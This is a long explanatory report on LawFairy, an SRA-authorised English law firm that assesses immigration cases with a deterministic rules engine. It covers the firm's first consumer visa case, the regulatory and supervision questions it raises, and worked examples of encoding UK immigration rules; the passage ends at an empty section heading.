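# LawFairy's first completed consumer case: how a rules-based law firm assessed a UK visa application, and how to judge the result

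## The case and the firm behind it

LawFairy is a law firm in England that assesses immigration cases with software, which applies written legal rules to the facts a client enters. No lawyer works on the individual assessment. On 10 November 2026 the trade news site Legal Futures reported that the firm had completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss national who obtained a UK visa. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, identifies him only as "Tony". LawFairy's assessment, which costs £149, identified the visa category that suited his circumstances, and a solicitor at a different firm then handled his successful application.

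### Visas, solicitors and advisers

People who need permission to live or work in the UK apply under a visa route, a category in the immigration rules with its own conditions. The Skilled Worker route, for people with a job offer from a UK employer, depends among other things on the salary and how the government classifies the job. Settlement, which is permission to stay indefinitely, usually depends on how long a person has lived in the UK and how much time they spent abroad during that period. A LawFairy spokesperson quoted in Global Legal Post's *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy* said that small factual differences can change the outcome entirely. Someone who qualifies easily under one route may fail under another, so an application under the wrong route can fail even if the rest of it was prepared carefully.

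The Home Office, the government department responsible for immigration, decides the application. Applicants can prepare it themselves or pay for help, and different regulators oversee the people who sell that help. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises and regulates law firms and solicitors, who are qualified lawyers. According to Expatica's *How to choose an immigration solicitor in London*, an immigration solicitor advises on the law, prepares evidence, checks for risks and deals with the Home Office where appropriate.

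In this report, an immigration adviser is someone registered to give immigration advice who is not a solicitor or a barrister (a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court). The Immigration Advice Authority, formerly the Office of the Immigration Services Commissioner, oversees these advisers. Legal Futures' *Immigration firm “advised beyond its competence”* calls immigration a unique area of legal practice because the law does not reserve the work for lawyers, but a statute regulates who may do it.

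### Tony's case

Tony already had an immigration adviser when he came to LawFairy. The firm told Legal Futures he had discovered that the adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. He had been paying for months and now faced a possible refusal.

Tony entered his circumstances into LawFairy's online assessment, which identified the appropriate route and set out the reasons. He said afterwards that he had "finally got a clear explanation of what had gone wrong" and of which route he should have been on, with reasoning he could follow. According to Rose, Tony knew about the mistake before he used the software, so what the software added was the correct category and an explanation of the error. There is no record of how he first learned of the problem.

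On the same day, LawFairy connected Tony with Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, a consultant solicitor at the law firm Setfords. According to her Setfords profile, *Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe*, she qualified as a barrister in 2008 and as a solicitor in 2014, and handles a broad range of immigration work. She found further unresolved issues in Tony's case and took the corrected application forward. It was approved in September 2026.

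Ashley-Tagoe said the software was quick to find the right route, drew attention to legal and practical problems in a case, and helped to pick out the points that call for professional judgement. The published account does not describe the issues she found herself, so it is unclear whether LawFairy's report had flagged them. The service worked as its designers intended if the report flagged these issues and left them for a lawyer. But if the report missed them, a client who stopped at the £149 assessment would have gone ahead on the right route with a flawed application.

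The visa route is also unpublished, so nobody outside the case can check the assessment by comparing Tony's facts with the rules. Tony paid Ashley-Tagoe's fee, which is unpublished too, and whatever the first adviser charged, in addition to the £149. His total spending could be several times £149 or much more.

It is also unclear whether the first application had reached the Home Office. Rose writes that the adviser had "prepared" it, which could describe a draft or a submitted form. Correcting a draft takes much less work than rescuing an application the Home Office is already considering.

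Everything public about the case comes from LawFairy, its client and the solicitor it sent him to, all of whom had reason to be pleased with the result. No account has appeared from the first adviser, whose registration status is unknown, or from anyone uninvolved in the case. The approval is a simple matter of fact, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But the description of the adviser's error is one side's view of a professional mistake, and the adviser might describe it differently.

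### The software

LawFairy's program is a rules engine, which applies written legal conditions to stated facts step by step. In a hypothetical example, a rule might require a minimum salary. The program compares the client's salary with that minimum and either moves on to the next condition or rules out that visa route. It also keeps an audit trail, a record of which rule it applied to which fact, so that a lawyer or the client can trace the conclusion to the rules and facts behind it.

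The firm describes this approach as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But if the programmer has misread a rule or the client types in the wrong date, the program will give the same wrong answer every time it runs.

Unlike a rules engine, a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT produces text by predicting what is likely to follow, and it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. LawFairy's founder, Raj Panasar, said in an interview in Artificial Lawyer's *LawFairy ‘Technology-Only Law Firm’ Gets Regulatory Approval* (2026) that such models "optimise for plausibility rather than correctness". LawFairy's rules engine determines the legal conclusions. The firm uses generative AI, the broader name for AI that produces text or other content, only to support the interface through which clients deal with the system.

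Whether to call the engine AI is a matter of taste, and Panasar himself has both used the term and avoided it. He described the engine to Artificial Lawyer as "deterministic (or symbolic) AI". In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, an article from the same month, he preferred to avoid the term because people now associate it with language models. Journalists' descriptions also vary. Global Legal Post called the firm "AI-powered", and Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, an article for the International Bar Association, wrote that it delivers its services entirely through AI. The Law Gazette was more accurate in comparing the technology to an expert system, an older kind of AI built from explicit rules.

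One commentator told Global Legal Post that pioneers such as Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, tried to encode legal rules decades ago, but that the resources of the time could not handle how open-ended law and language are. LawFairy addresses this by staying in areas of law that depend heavily on fixed criteria.

### From law partner to law firm

Panasar was a partner in the London office of the US firm Cleary Gottlieb and then a corporate finance partner at Hogan Lovells, a large international firm. His background was not in immigration law. He learned to code and left in 2021 to build the system. LawFairy Limited, which owns the technology, was incorporated on 11 February that year, according to its entry in the official register of UK companies (Companies House, *Company Overview for LAWFAIRY LIMITED (13195606)*). Panasar designed the rule structure himself, drawing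 on what he told Artificial Lawyer was 30 years in legal practice.

Five years passed before the project became a law firm. On 24 February 2026 LawFairy (2026) announced that the SRA had authorised LawFairy Services Limited, a separate company that delivers the regulated service. The firm believed it was the first technology-only firm in England and Wales to rely on a fully deterministic model. The qualification about the model is necessary because in 2025 the SRA had authorised Garfield.Law, whose system combines fixed rules with a language model. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes it as the first authorised firm to offer its service solely through an AI-powered assistant.

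LawFairy was authorised in February 2026. The firm announced it that month, the Law Gazette reported at the time that authorisation had come "this month", and Thomas, writing in April, also gives February. The November report on Tony's case mistakenly dates the authorisation to "last year", which would mean 2025.

Two days after announcing the authorisation, LawFairy (2026) said it would focus on immigration. It cited the pace of change in the field, including a 32% rise in salary thresholds in April 2024 and restructured job classifications. Panasar had told Legal Futures that he saw "a real gap between the need and access" in immigration law.

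The technology had a charitable use before it had paying consumers. On 3 March Hogan Lovells (2026), Panasar's former firm, announced that it had worked with LawFairy on a system for KIND UK, a children's charity partnership. The system uses plain-English questions to assess whether an undocumented child may be able to register as British, then produces a report that helps staff sort cases and decide what to do next. Immigration lawyers at Central England Law Centre, a legal advice charity, contributed their expertise. Hogan Lovells put the number of undocumented children in the UK at about 215,000 and said legal aid is generally unavailable for this work. One of its partners, Yasmin Waljee, said the collaboration had taken "many years", so at least some of the development happened well before the SRA's decision.

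LawFairy had expected to open to the public in March but opened on 2 April, when it announced that its platform covered more than 55 immigration and nationality routes (LawFairy, 2026). By November, it covered more than 70. Rose reports that the consumer service was still at an early stage at that point and that the firm was still testing the process.

### What "technology-only" covers

The phrase "technology-only law firm" can mislead readers about how Tony got his visa, because a lawyer at another firm did a good deal of work after LawFairy's software had run, for a separate fee. Seb Jenks, LawFairy's head of commercial, told Artificial Lawyer that the phrase means a firm "operating without traditional lawyers delivering the outcomes". By outcomes he meant LawFairy's own, chiefly the eligibility report, which assesses the routes open to a person and gives reasons. Lawyers design the rules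 and check them before the software runs.

LawFairy leaves some work to lawyers. Its authorisation announcement said it could deliver an outcome directly where a matter falls entirely within fixed rules. Where a matter needs interpretation, negotiation or strategy, the platform prepares a case file for a traditional law firm. Jenks told Thomas that work needing human input includes judging whether a person is credible, deciding claims for protection, and weighing whether a decision interferes too much with someone's right to private and family life. Clients can also bring in a lawyer at any stage, whatever the software has concluded.

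Panasar calls the firm "a new layer between the public and the legal profession", which describes this case better than the label does. LawFairy supplied the first answer and an introduction to a solicitor. Ashley-Tagoe found the remaining problems and handled the application, which the Home Office granted. The case is therefore evidence about software and a solicitor combined. It does not directly show how a consumer would fare with the report alone, though LawFairy sells the report on its own and leaves buyers to decide whether to use a lawyer.

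LawFairy also sells subscriptions to law firms and immigration advisers, but the phrase "first completed case for a consumer" excludes their cases, as well as those of any children the KIND system may have helped. Tony was not necessarily the first consumer to buy an assessment. A visa application can take months after the report arrives, and many buyers may never tell LawFairy what the Home Office decided. The firm has not said how many other people had bought a report by November.

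## Getting a law firm authorised when software produces the assessment

LawFairy needed a regulator's permission before it could put its rules engine online and charge £149 for a report. Anyone may sell advice in many areas of English law, but selling immigration advice without being qualified is a crime.

### Who may give immigration advice

Section 84 of the *Immigration and Asylum Act 1999* bars people from providing immigration advice or services unless they are "qualified", which here means having the right permission. In the 2014 version of the section, since superseded, three main groups qualify: people registered with the Immigration Services Commissioner, who heads the Immigration Advice Authority; people authorised by another legal regulator; and people supervised by someone in either group. The Home Office's *Increased powers for the Immigration Services Commissioner* lists the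 SRA among those other regulators.

Breaking the rule is an offence under section 91 of the *Immigration and Asylum Act 1999*. The maximum sentence is six months in prison in the lower criminal courts and two years in the higher ones. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, or because of a director's neglect, the director is guilty too, so the founder of an unauthorised visa service could go to prison. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that a 2025 Act added powers against unlawful advisers, including civil powers meant to allow faster action.

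A business needs permission only if what it sells counts as advice. The Immigration Advice Authority's *Immigration Assistance* (2025) distinguishes general information from advice on an individual's case. A community group can hand out a booklet about a visa scheme without registering. But if a woman whose marriage has broken down asks the group about her options, it must register before it answers, because it would be giving an opinion based on what she has told it. LawFairy's eligibility report is clearly advice in this sense. The test depends on what the client receives, so it makes no obvious difference that a program worked out the answer. LawFairy would have needed permission even if it had given the report away, since charities need it too.

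The rule covers only advice given in the UK, a gap that matters more for software than for people. In one of the Authority's examples, a student in Belfast consults an immigration firm in Dublin, which does not have to register unless its staff come to meet her in Northern Ireland. By the same reasoning, a company abroad could sell UK visa assessments online without British permission, and its customers would have none of the protection that comes with that permission.

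### Why the SRA was the right regulator

LawFairy had two possible regulators. The Immigration Advice Authority's system suits it badly because, although organisations register, the individual who gives the advice must have had relevant training and passed an assessment, and at LawFairy no individual gives the advice. The Immigration Services Commissioner must also cancel the registration of any adviser who is not fit and competent. In *Hossein Kesejini v Immigration Services Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal dismissed an appeal by an adviser who had lost his registration. The Commissioner had concluded, among other things, that he took fees for a visa application before his clients met its basic requirements.

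The SRA, by contrast, can authorise a firm itself. According to its guidance, *Immigration work*, any firm it authorises is "qualified" under the 1999 Act. Authorisation therefore solved LawFairy's problem by making the company the qualified adviser.

Hiring a solicitor would not have done the same. The government guidance *OISC regulation and solicitors* explains that the SRA does not regulate solicitors individually to give immigration advice when they work for an ordinary fee-charging company. Under section 84, the permission covers only advice that a firm provides in England and Wales. The client can be anywhere, which suits a visa business because many of its customers have not yet arrived in the UK.

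### What every law firm must have

The SRA makes identifiable people responsible for most of an authorised firm's duties. The firm's managers are jointly responsible for its compliance with the SRA's code of conduct. Every firm must also have a compliance officer for legal practice, who has to take all reasonable steps to see that the firm follows the rules. The firm itself needs a minimum level of insurance to protect clients, systems and controls that keep it within the law, and an effective way of supervising its clients' cases.

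Under Rule 9.4 of the authorisation rules, someone who has practised as a lawyer for at least three years must supervise the firm's regulated work. Panasar easily meets that requirement. But *Effective supervision*, the SRA's general guidance, adds that supervisors should have experience in the relevant area of law, and his was in corporate work. The supervisor can come from outside the firm, so LawFairy could contract an immigration lawyer for the role. Its authorisation announcement does not identify the supervisor or the compliance officer.

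### Garfield's checks and LawFairy's

The SRA said that before authorising Garfield.Law, the debt-recovery firm whose system includes a language model, it sought reassurance that the firm had processes for checking the quality of its work, keeping client information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest. It also checked how the firm managed the risk of hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, where that risk is high, and takes no step without the client's approval. The firm agreed to closer oversight of claims during its launch, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

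The SRA has said much less about LawFairy. A spokesperson told Thomas that it authorised the firm "in the same way we authorise any law firm we regulate". This probably means that LawFairy met the ordinary requirements and that the SRA did not create a special category for it. The statement doesn't show whether the regulator tested the software, asked for closer checks at launch or attached conditions. Nick Leale of the law firm CM Murray was making an informed guess as an outsider when he told Global Legal Post that the SRA would "no doubt" have examined how the firm informs clients, protects data and oversees the advice.

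Some of Garfield's checks, such as those for conflicts of interest, would make equal sense at LawFairy, which sells both to people who want visas and to the employers who sponsor them. Those two groups do not always want the same thing. Hallucinations are less of a worry when fixed rules decide the result. Step-by-step approval also matters less, because LawFairy's report leaves the client to decide what to do next, whereas Garfield helps to pursue a claim through the courts.

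Panasar told Legal Futures that the SRA's authorisation process was "rigorous" and that the key moment came when the regulator understood that the rules were built into the system and that its decisions could be audited. He said the same of the insurers who cover the firm against negligence claims. Neither the SRA nor an insurer has confirmed this publicly, but it is believable, because a regulator can ask to see the rule behind any result, which it cannot easily do with a language model.

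However, tracing an error helps only once someone has noticed it. Insurers also have a particular reason to be careful with this kind of firm, because if a salary rule is misread in the engine, the mistake affects every client whose case depends on that rule, and the claims could arrive together. A solicitor who misreads the same rule may get only a handful of cases wrong before a colleague spots it.

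### Why only one of the two companies is regulated

LawFairy Limited licenses its technology to LawFairy Services Limited, the authorised law firm. According to LawFairy, LawFairy Limited provides no regulated legal services and has no SRA authorisation. It does not need authorisation if it only supplies software and never advises an individual about their own case.

LawFairy has not explained why it chose this structure, but it has obvious commercial uses. The technology company can raise money or sell its software elsewhere without making those activities part of a law firm's business. One hint of this is a note in the announcement that nothing in it relates to LawFairy Limited's "investment characteristics".

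The split should not leave clients much worse off, at least on paper. Under the SRA's code for firms, a firm remains accountable for work it carries out through others, including those it contracts with. If the licensed engine contains a mistake, LawFairy Services Limited is accountable for it and cannot send the client to the software company instead.

In practice, the regulated company still depends on the unregulated one to correct a rule. Panasar told Artificial Lawyer that "we own the legal logic layer entirely" and can therefore audit and update it as the law changes. That is true of the two companies together, but the law firm itself only holds a licence, and how quickly it can insist on a correction depends on terms that LawFairy has not published. This may never matter while Panasar is behind both companies, but it could if one of them were sold.

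### Does the software need supervision?

In the same Legal Futures interview, Panasar said that the system had been through thousands of tests, some by immigration lawyers, to make sure it gave the correct answers. As a result, in the site's paraphrase, it "does not require ongoing supervision". He may have meant only that no lawyer has to read each report before it goes out. LawFairy's own announcement that month suggests this narrower meaning, because the company said that lawyers "design and oversee" the legal frameworks in the platform. The broader claim, that nobody needs to check the output once testing is over, would be much harder to defend.

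The SRA has since said much more about supervision, because of a court case unrelated to software. On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal gave judgment in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a dispute about the conduct of litigation. This is the formal running of a court case, which the law reserves for authorised people. According to a summary by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a commercial law firm, unauthorised staff can carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised person who remains responsible for those tasks. Delegating them requires proper direction, management, supervision and control.

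*Mazur* does not directly settle anything about LawFairy, because a visa assessment is not litigation and a rules engine is not a member of staff. It is more relevant to firms like Garfield that help clients bring claims. But the SRA responded to the ruling by rewriting its supervision guidance for all kinds of legal work. The SRA (2026) published the new version on 12 June, and Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that it grew from nine pages to 24. The guidance creates no new duties, but the SRA takes it into account when enforcing existing ones.

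Parts of the SRA's position on supervision help LawFairy. The SRA accepts that there is no single model of supervision and that a firm can control work through a well-designed process instead of a lawyer's instructions on each case. For standardised, broadly low-risk work, a supervisor may need to see only a small sample. LawFairy's work is highly standardised because its engine applies the same written conditions to every client.

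The work may not be low-risk. In its separate guidance on immigration, the SRA warns that poor advice can end in deportation, with little chance of putting things right. It expects a supervising solicitor to know something about each case or to check a meaningful sample, and for asylum work it suggests that the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. Checking whether a salary meets a threshold is very different from handling an asylum claim, but a wrong answer can still lead to someone losing their right to stay. None of the guidance allows a firm to leave all its cases unchecked.

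The same document describes a case that casts doubt on Panasar's claim. A solicitor was supposed to supervise someone who gave immigration advice outside his firm. He told the SRA that this person was competent enough not to need close supervision. The investigators found no evidence that he had reviewed or signed off any files, and the SRA began making his obligations clear to him. Thousands of software tests are a better argument than a solicitor's confidence in an adviser, because others can inspect the test results. But both arguments rely on past performance, which does not show that today's work is right.

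When a rules engine starts giving wrong answers, it is usually because the law has changed. The general guidance includes a similar fictional example about property leases. A firm builds a detailed template for advising buyers from one housing developer, and a team of paralegals uses it. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, so clients keep receiving advice about the old ones. The supervising partner does not meaningfully check the outgoing advice. LawFairy's greatest risk is the same failure, with an encoded visa rule in place of the template and software that cannot detect anything odd in place of the paralegals. Panasar says he adjusts the rules whenever legislation or a court ruling requires it, but the thousands of earlier tests cannot show that he has adjusted them correctly.

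The SRA also expects a standard process for sending unusual cases to a supervisor. LawFairy's system flags matters that need human judgement, but it can only flag what its designers anticipated. Sönke Lund, who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, told Thomas that one danger is failing to recognise that the facts engage an exception the rules do not capture. The client would then receive a confident report without any warning to the supervisor. This is a strong argument for sampling reports that the system did not flag. For human work, the SRA likewise recommends that the sample include files nobody asked the supervisor to look at.

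So Panasar's claim holds in its narrow form. LawFairy can probably do without a lawyer on each assessment, provided someone suitably experienced samples the reports, retests the rules after each change in the law and keeps a record of both. LawFairy may already do this, but it has not published any description of such checks, and the testing Panasar described would not be enough by itself.

### What the AI rules add

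Under the June guidance's short section on AI, firms must make sure that work produced with AI's help receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and that an authorised individual keeps ultimate responsibility for it. If the engine counts as AI, reviewing only a sample of its assessments may still be "appropriate", but a firm that reviewed none would plainly be in breach.

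On 17 August, the SRA issued a formal warning to the profession, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which defines AI as technology that can produce outputs "which have not been explicitly determined or programmed in advance". LawFairy's programmers determine in advance what follows from each combination of facts, so under that definition its engine falls outside the warning. The definition is also consistent with Panasar's preference for not calling the engine AI.

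Most of the SRA's warning concerns problems that a rules engine does not have. According to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*, the SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026 and was still investigating some of them. They involve inaccurate legal citations, supervision and confidentiality. The reports are not findings of misconduct, and their number is a poor guide to how common misuse is, because nobody knows how many solicitors use AI or how often they fail to report a mistake. The court cases the SRA cites mainly involve lawyers who put invented authorities before judges. LawFairy's assessments do not go before a judge, and its engine cannot invent a case.

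The part on confidentiality is more relevant, because LawFairy uses generative AI in its interface. The SRA tells firms to enter client information into AI systems only where contracts and technical safeguards protect it, and warns that paid tools can be as risky as free ones. It cites a 2026 immigration case in which the Upper Tribunal said that putting client letters or Home Office decisions into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. People who ask about visas disclose their travel, family life and sometimes a past refusal. How far the warning applies to LawFairy depends on how much of this information reaches the language model, which the firm did not explain in its authorisation announcement.

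Whatever technology it uses, LawFairy must also give a competent service, keep clients' affairs confidential, avoid misleading them and be able to justify its decisions to the SRA. The audit trail gives it an advantage over many human advisers in justifying decisions. The firm must also take account of each client's needs and circumstances. Legal Futures reports that if the system detects that a user is vulnerable, it recommends seeking advice earlier.

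Other instructions assume a human adviser. The SRA wants supervisors to talk directly with the people they supervise, which has no equivalent when a program produces the work. It also tells immigration solicitors to check directly with clients that they understand the advice. This instruction is harder to set aside, because a client with limited English can misunderstand a written report as easily as a conversation. Clear reasons help, and Tony said he understood the ones he was given, but a firm that never speaks to its clients needs another way to check that they understand.

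### How other countries treat such firms

When Thomas surveyed the subject in April 2026, drawing mainly on interviews with practising lawyers, no other jurisdiction had followed the SRA in authorising firms of this kind. India bars non-lawyers from owning law firms. Pranav Srivastava, a partner at a New Delhi firm, said the country also prefers lawyers to lead the adoption of AI. An ownership ban would not exclude a founder like Panasar, but it could make raising money from outside investors difficult.

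In the United States, Utah and Arizona are among the states opening the legal market to new kinds of business, including ones built on technology. Some Canadian provinces have set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new legal services under controlled conditions. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox where developers can test AI systems before selling them, but the Act covers AI in general and does not give anyone permission to practise law. The SRA authorised LawFairy as an ordinary law firm, so it did not have to start in a sandbox.

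## Turning immigration rules into a program

LawFairy could assess Tony's case because someone had already translated the Immigration Rules, the Home Office's published criteria for deciding applications, into conditions that a computer can check. The Home Office writes those rules for caseworkers and lawyers, who can use common sense when a rule has a gap or is badly worded. A program can't, so whoever encodes a rule must settle every detail beforehand.

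### What LawFairy has disclosed

LawFairy calls its engine FairyLogic. Panasar told Artificial Lawyer that the firm encodes "statutory and policy criteria" into structured decision pathways. In announcing its focus on immigration, LawFairy said the engine covers work visas, settlement and citizenship. For work visas, it starts from the occupation code, the number the government's job classification gives each kind of work. For settlement and citizenship, it also calculates residence and absences.

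LawFairy has not published the engine's code, a list of the paragraphs it has encoded or any test results. The thousands of tests that Panasar mentioned to Legal Futures would be more informative if he had also said how many the engine failed at first, and why. The Law Gazette likened the software to that in commercial flight simulators, where every step must be auditable. The comparison is fair as to auditing, but immigration rules, unlike the laws of aerodynamics, change several times a year.

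The worked examples below illustrate the general technique. They are not LawFairy's code, and FairyLogic may handle the same rules differently.

### From legal text to program

The savings requirement for Skilled Workers is short enough to show the whole procedure. Under the Home Office's *Immigration Rules Appendix Skilled Worker*, applicants must have held at least £1,270 for 28 days. Alternatively, an employer with an A rating from the Home Office can certify that it will support them for the first month if necessary. Applicants who have been in the UK with permission for at least 12 months when they apply do not have to show any money.

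The programmer first splits this text into conditions with yes or no answers, then joins them with "and", "or" and "unless". The applicant must have £1,270 and have held it for 28 days, or have a certificate from an A-rated employer, unless the 12 months in the UK exempt them. The programmer must also group the conditions correctly. If the 28 days are attached to both alternatives, the program will require a month of savings even from people whose employer has promised to support them.

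The programmer must next define the terms. Another appendix governs what counts as funds, and a Home Office register shows which employers have an A rating. The programmer also has to get the dates right, because the 12 months run up to the date of application, which may be weeks after the client uses the software. It is best to store the £1,270 separately, with the date it took effect, so that the programmer can change the amount without rewriting the rule and the engine can still check an old application against the old figure.

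Each condition then gets a label showing the paragraph it came from, here SW 15.1 to SW 15.3. These labels make up the audit trail, and they need dates because paragraph numbers can change. In April 2025 the limit on absences from the UK was paragraph CR 2.1 of the Home Office's *Immigration Rules Appendix Continuous Residence*. It is now CR 3.1, and CR 2.1 deals with when a person counts as lawfully present, so a lawyer following an undated reference to CR 2.1 would find the wrong rule.

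Finally, someone tests the program, ideally a lawyer who did not help write it. The tester works out the answers to a set of cases by hand and compares them with the program's. The set should include cases on either side of every limit, such as savings of £1,269 and £1,270. When the Home Office amends the rule, the programmer and the lawyer repeat these steps.

### A salary test

Most Skilled Workers must earn at least a general threshold and at least the going rate, a separate minimum for each occupation. Lee & Thompson's *UK Budget 2026* (2026), a law firm's note published on 1 December, gives the general threshold as £41,700. In April 2026, the table in the Home Office's *Immigration Rules Appendix Skilled Occupations* listed a going rate of £45,600 for IT network professionals (occupation code 2137) working a 37.5-hour week. Withers' *UK Budget 2026* (2026), another law firm's note, confirmed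 on 24 November that both requirements still applied and that the government still based going rates on median pay.

Suppose an employer offers a network engineer £46,000 a year. The table below runs the test twice, changing only the hours.

| Step | 37.5-hour week | 40-hour week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the occupation code | 2137 | 2137 | SW 6.1, SW 6.2 |
| Count guaranteed basic pay | £46,000 | £46,000 | SW 14.1, SW 14.2 |
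| Is it at least £41,700? | Yes | Yes | Option A |
| Adjust the going rate for hours | £45,600 | £48,640 | SW 14.4 |
| Is pay at least the adjusted rate? | Yes | No | SW 8.1 |
| Result under option A | Pass | Fail | |

The adjusted rate in the third column is £45,600 × 40 ÷ 37.5. The engineer would earn the same salary in both jobs, but the longer week cuts the hourly pay from £23.59 to £22.12, below the going rate of £23.38. A program that always adjusts for hours will catch this shortfall, which someone comparing the offer with the published £45,600 could easily miss.

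The definition of salary can also reverse the result. If the £46,000 consisted of £44,000 in basic pay and a guaranteed £2,000 bonus, the engineer would fail even at 37.5 hours, because the rules exclude bonuses, guaranteed or not.

An applicant who fails option A may still qualify under one of the other ten options, lettered B to K, which set lower requirements for some applicants. New entrants, who include anyone under 26 on the date of application, need a salary of at least £33,400 and at least 70% of the going rate. Accounting for the table's minimum hourly rate, that comes to about £35,600 for this job at 40 hours a week. A 25-year-old engineer who met the other conditions for new entrants would therefore pass comfortably with an offer on which a 35-year-old would fail.

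The result also depends on the occupation code in the first row of the table. If the employer described the engineer as an IT tester, code 2136, the going rate for 40 hours would fall to about £43,950 and the £46,000 salary would pass. To guard against this, the Home Office requires the employer to choose an appropriate code, and the caseworker can refuse the application if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the employer avoided a more appropriate code because its going rate was higher. An engine can calculate the result for any code instantly, but the right code depends on the work the engineer will do.

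### Counting days abroad

Skilled Workers who want to settle must show continuous residence, and long absences break it. The April 2026 rules, recorded on the immigration law site Free Movement as *Immigration Rules Appendix Continuous Residence* (2026), allow applicants up to 180 days abroad in any 12-month period, or longer if certain exceptions apply. The Home Office's *Continuous residence guidance* (2026), dated 5 June, applies the same limit, and its *Statement of changes to the Immigration Rules* (2026), published on 3 September, lists no amendment to that limit among the changes due by 9 December.

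Suppose a Skilled Worker applying in December 2026 was abroad for every whole day from 3 September 2024 to 31 March 2025. She was away for 120 days in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a program that counted by calendar year would pass her. But the 12 months beginning on 3 September 2024 contain all 210 days, 30 more than the limit. An engine that follows the current rule could work like this:

1. List every whole day abroad. The Home Office ignores part days, so days of travel usually do not count.
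2. Remove any days that fall under an exception.
3. For each remaining day, count the days abroad in the 12 months that start on it.
4. Compare the largest total with 180. Exactly 180 passes and 181 fails.

Counting in fixed years is an understandable mistake because the law used to work that way. *RN, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State*, a judgment on the National Archives' website, quotes a rule in force from December 2012 that allowed up to 180 days of absence in each of the five consecutive 12-month periods before the application. For someone who applied on 31 December, those periods were calendar years, so the absence in the example would have been allowed. In *Change in how the ‘continuous residence’ 180 days limit on absences*, the University of Oxford warned staff that they could no longer split a long absence across two periods.

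The old method still applies to absences during any permission the Home Office granted before 11 January 2018. Few people applying for settlement after five years can still be affected, since a five-year period ending in December 2026 began in December 2021. An engine that covers these applicants needs both methods and must choose between them by the date of the grant.

The end date of the five years is another complication, because applicants can count back from the date of application, any date up to 28 days later or the date of the decision, whichever suits them best. If the woman's 210 days abroad had been the first 210 days of her five years, counting back from 28 days after the application would leave 182 of them, two over the limit. If the Home Office took 30 days to decide, counting back from the decision would leave 180 and she would qualify. The decision date isn't known when the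 engine runs, but a good report would include the option of applying a month later to avoid the problem, if her current permission lasted that long.

### The nationality program of 1986

Computer scientists showed four decades ago that a machine could apply rules like these. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London encoded a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981, which determines who is a British citizen, in the programming language Prolog. A Prolog programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them.

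Under the Act's opening rule, a person born in the UK after the Act came into force is a citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled in the UK at the time of the birth. The Prolog version was written in almost the same way, as a conclusion followed by "if" and a set of conditions. To find out whether someone was a citizen, the program worked backwards, looking for a rule with that conclusion and trying to establish each condition in turn. It asked the user for any missing facts, and could then display the chain of rules as an explanation, much like the audit trail that LawFairy advertises.

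The Act was a good choice because it was new, so courts had not yet added many interpretations, and much of it consisted of definitions. The team still had to revise early rules when they reached later sections. For example, they had begun by encoding whether a person was a citizen, but some later sections also depended on when the person had become one and under which provision. Other parts of the Act depend on what a parent's status would have been if the parent had not died, and these needed extra rules.

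Negative conditions caused a deeper problem, because Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. This suits the Act's rule on newborn babies found abandoned in the UK, who count as born there to a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. It is dangerous elsewhere, because missing information doesn't mean the answer is "no". An immigration engine with no record of whether a client has overstayed a visa should ask, and it should not treat a skipped question as evidence that the client never overstayed.

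The program also could not determine whether someone was "of good character", so the user had to decide. The Act requires this of people applying for naturalisation, the usual way for an adult migrant to become a citizen.

Richard Susskind took a somewhat different approach in the late 1980s, when he and the lawyer Phillip Capper built the Latent Damage System, which dealt with the time limits for suing over damage that stays hidden for years. It drew on Capper's legal expertise as well as the wording of the statute. FairyLogic also needs both. The 180-day rule, for example, does not specify how to treat a day spent partly in the UK, so the programmer has to find the answer in the Home Office's guidance.

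Critics objected that legal words have no precise boundaries. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart had illustrated the point with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car is unclear, and a dictionary cannot settle it. Philip Leith criticized legal programming on similar grounds in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), arguing that a rule cannot be separated from how people interpret it.

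The exceptions to the 180-day limit support the critics. Days abroad do not count if the reason was "compelling and compassionate personal circumstances", such as the life-threatening illness of a close family member. Home Office guidance lists parents, siblings, aunts and uncles, among others. It does not list cousins, but it tells caseworkers to judge each case on its merits and to consider whether the absence was planned and whether the applicant could have avoided it. If the woman in the example had spent 40 of her 210 days abroad nursing a dying cousin, the remaining 170 would be within the limit. A program can subtract the 40 days, but it cannot predict whether a caseworker will accept the reason.

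The objection is much weaker when applied to counting days. The Home Office has defined what counts as a day, so "more than 180 days" has a precise meaning. A vague exception doesn't make the rest of the rule unusable, because most people's absences total well under 180 days and they never need it. A rules engine is useful if it can recognise the unclear cases and pass them on.

AORA sold this kind of software for UK immigration before LawFairy did. Its *Automated UK Citizenship and Work Visa Eligibility Assessment*, an entry in a government software catalogue, describes nationality law written as rules in Python, a programming language. The product also checks eligibility for work visas, cites the legal provisions behind each result and fills in Home Office forms, for between £2.90 and £75 a transaction. The catalogue entry belongs to a purchasing scheme that opened in late 2024, more than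 a year before the SRA authorised LawFairy. AORA presents its product mainly as a tool for organisations and their caseworkers. LawFairy's innovation was to sell such assessments directly to the public as a regulated law firm.

### How encoding goes wrong

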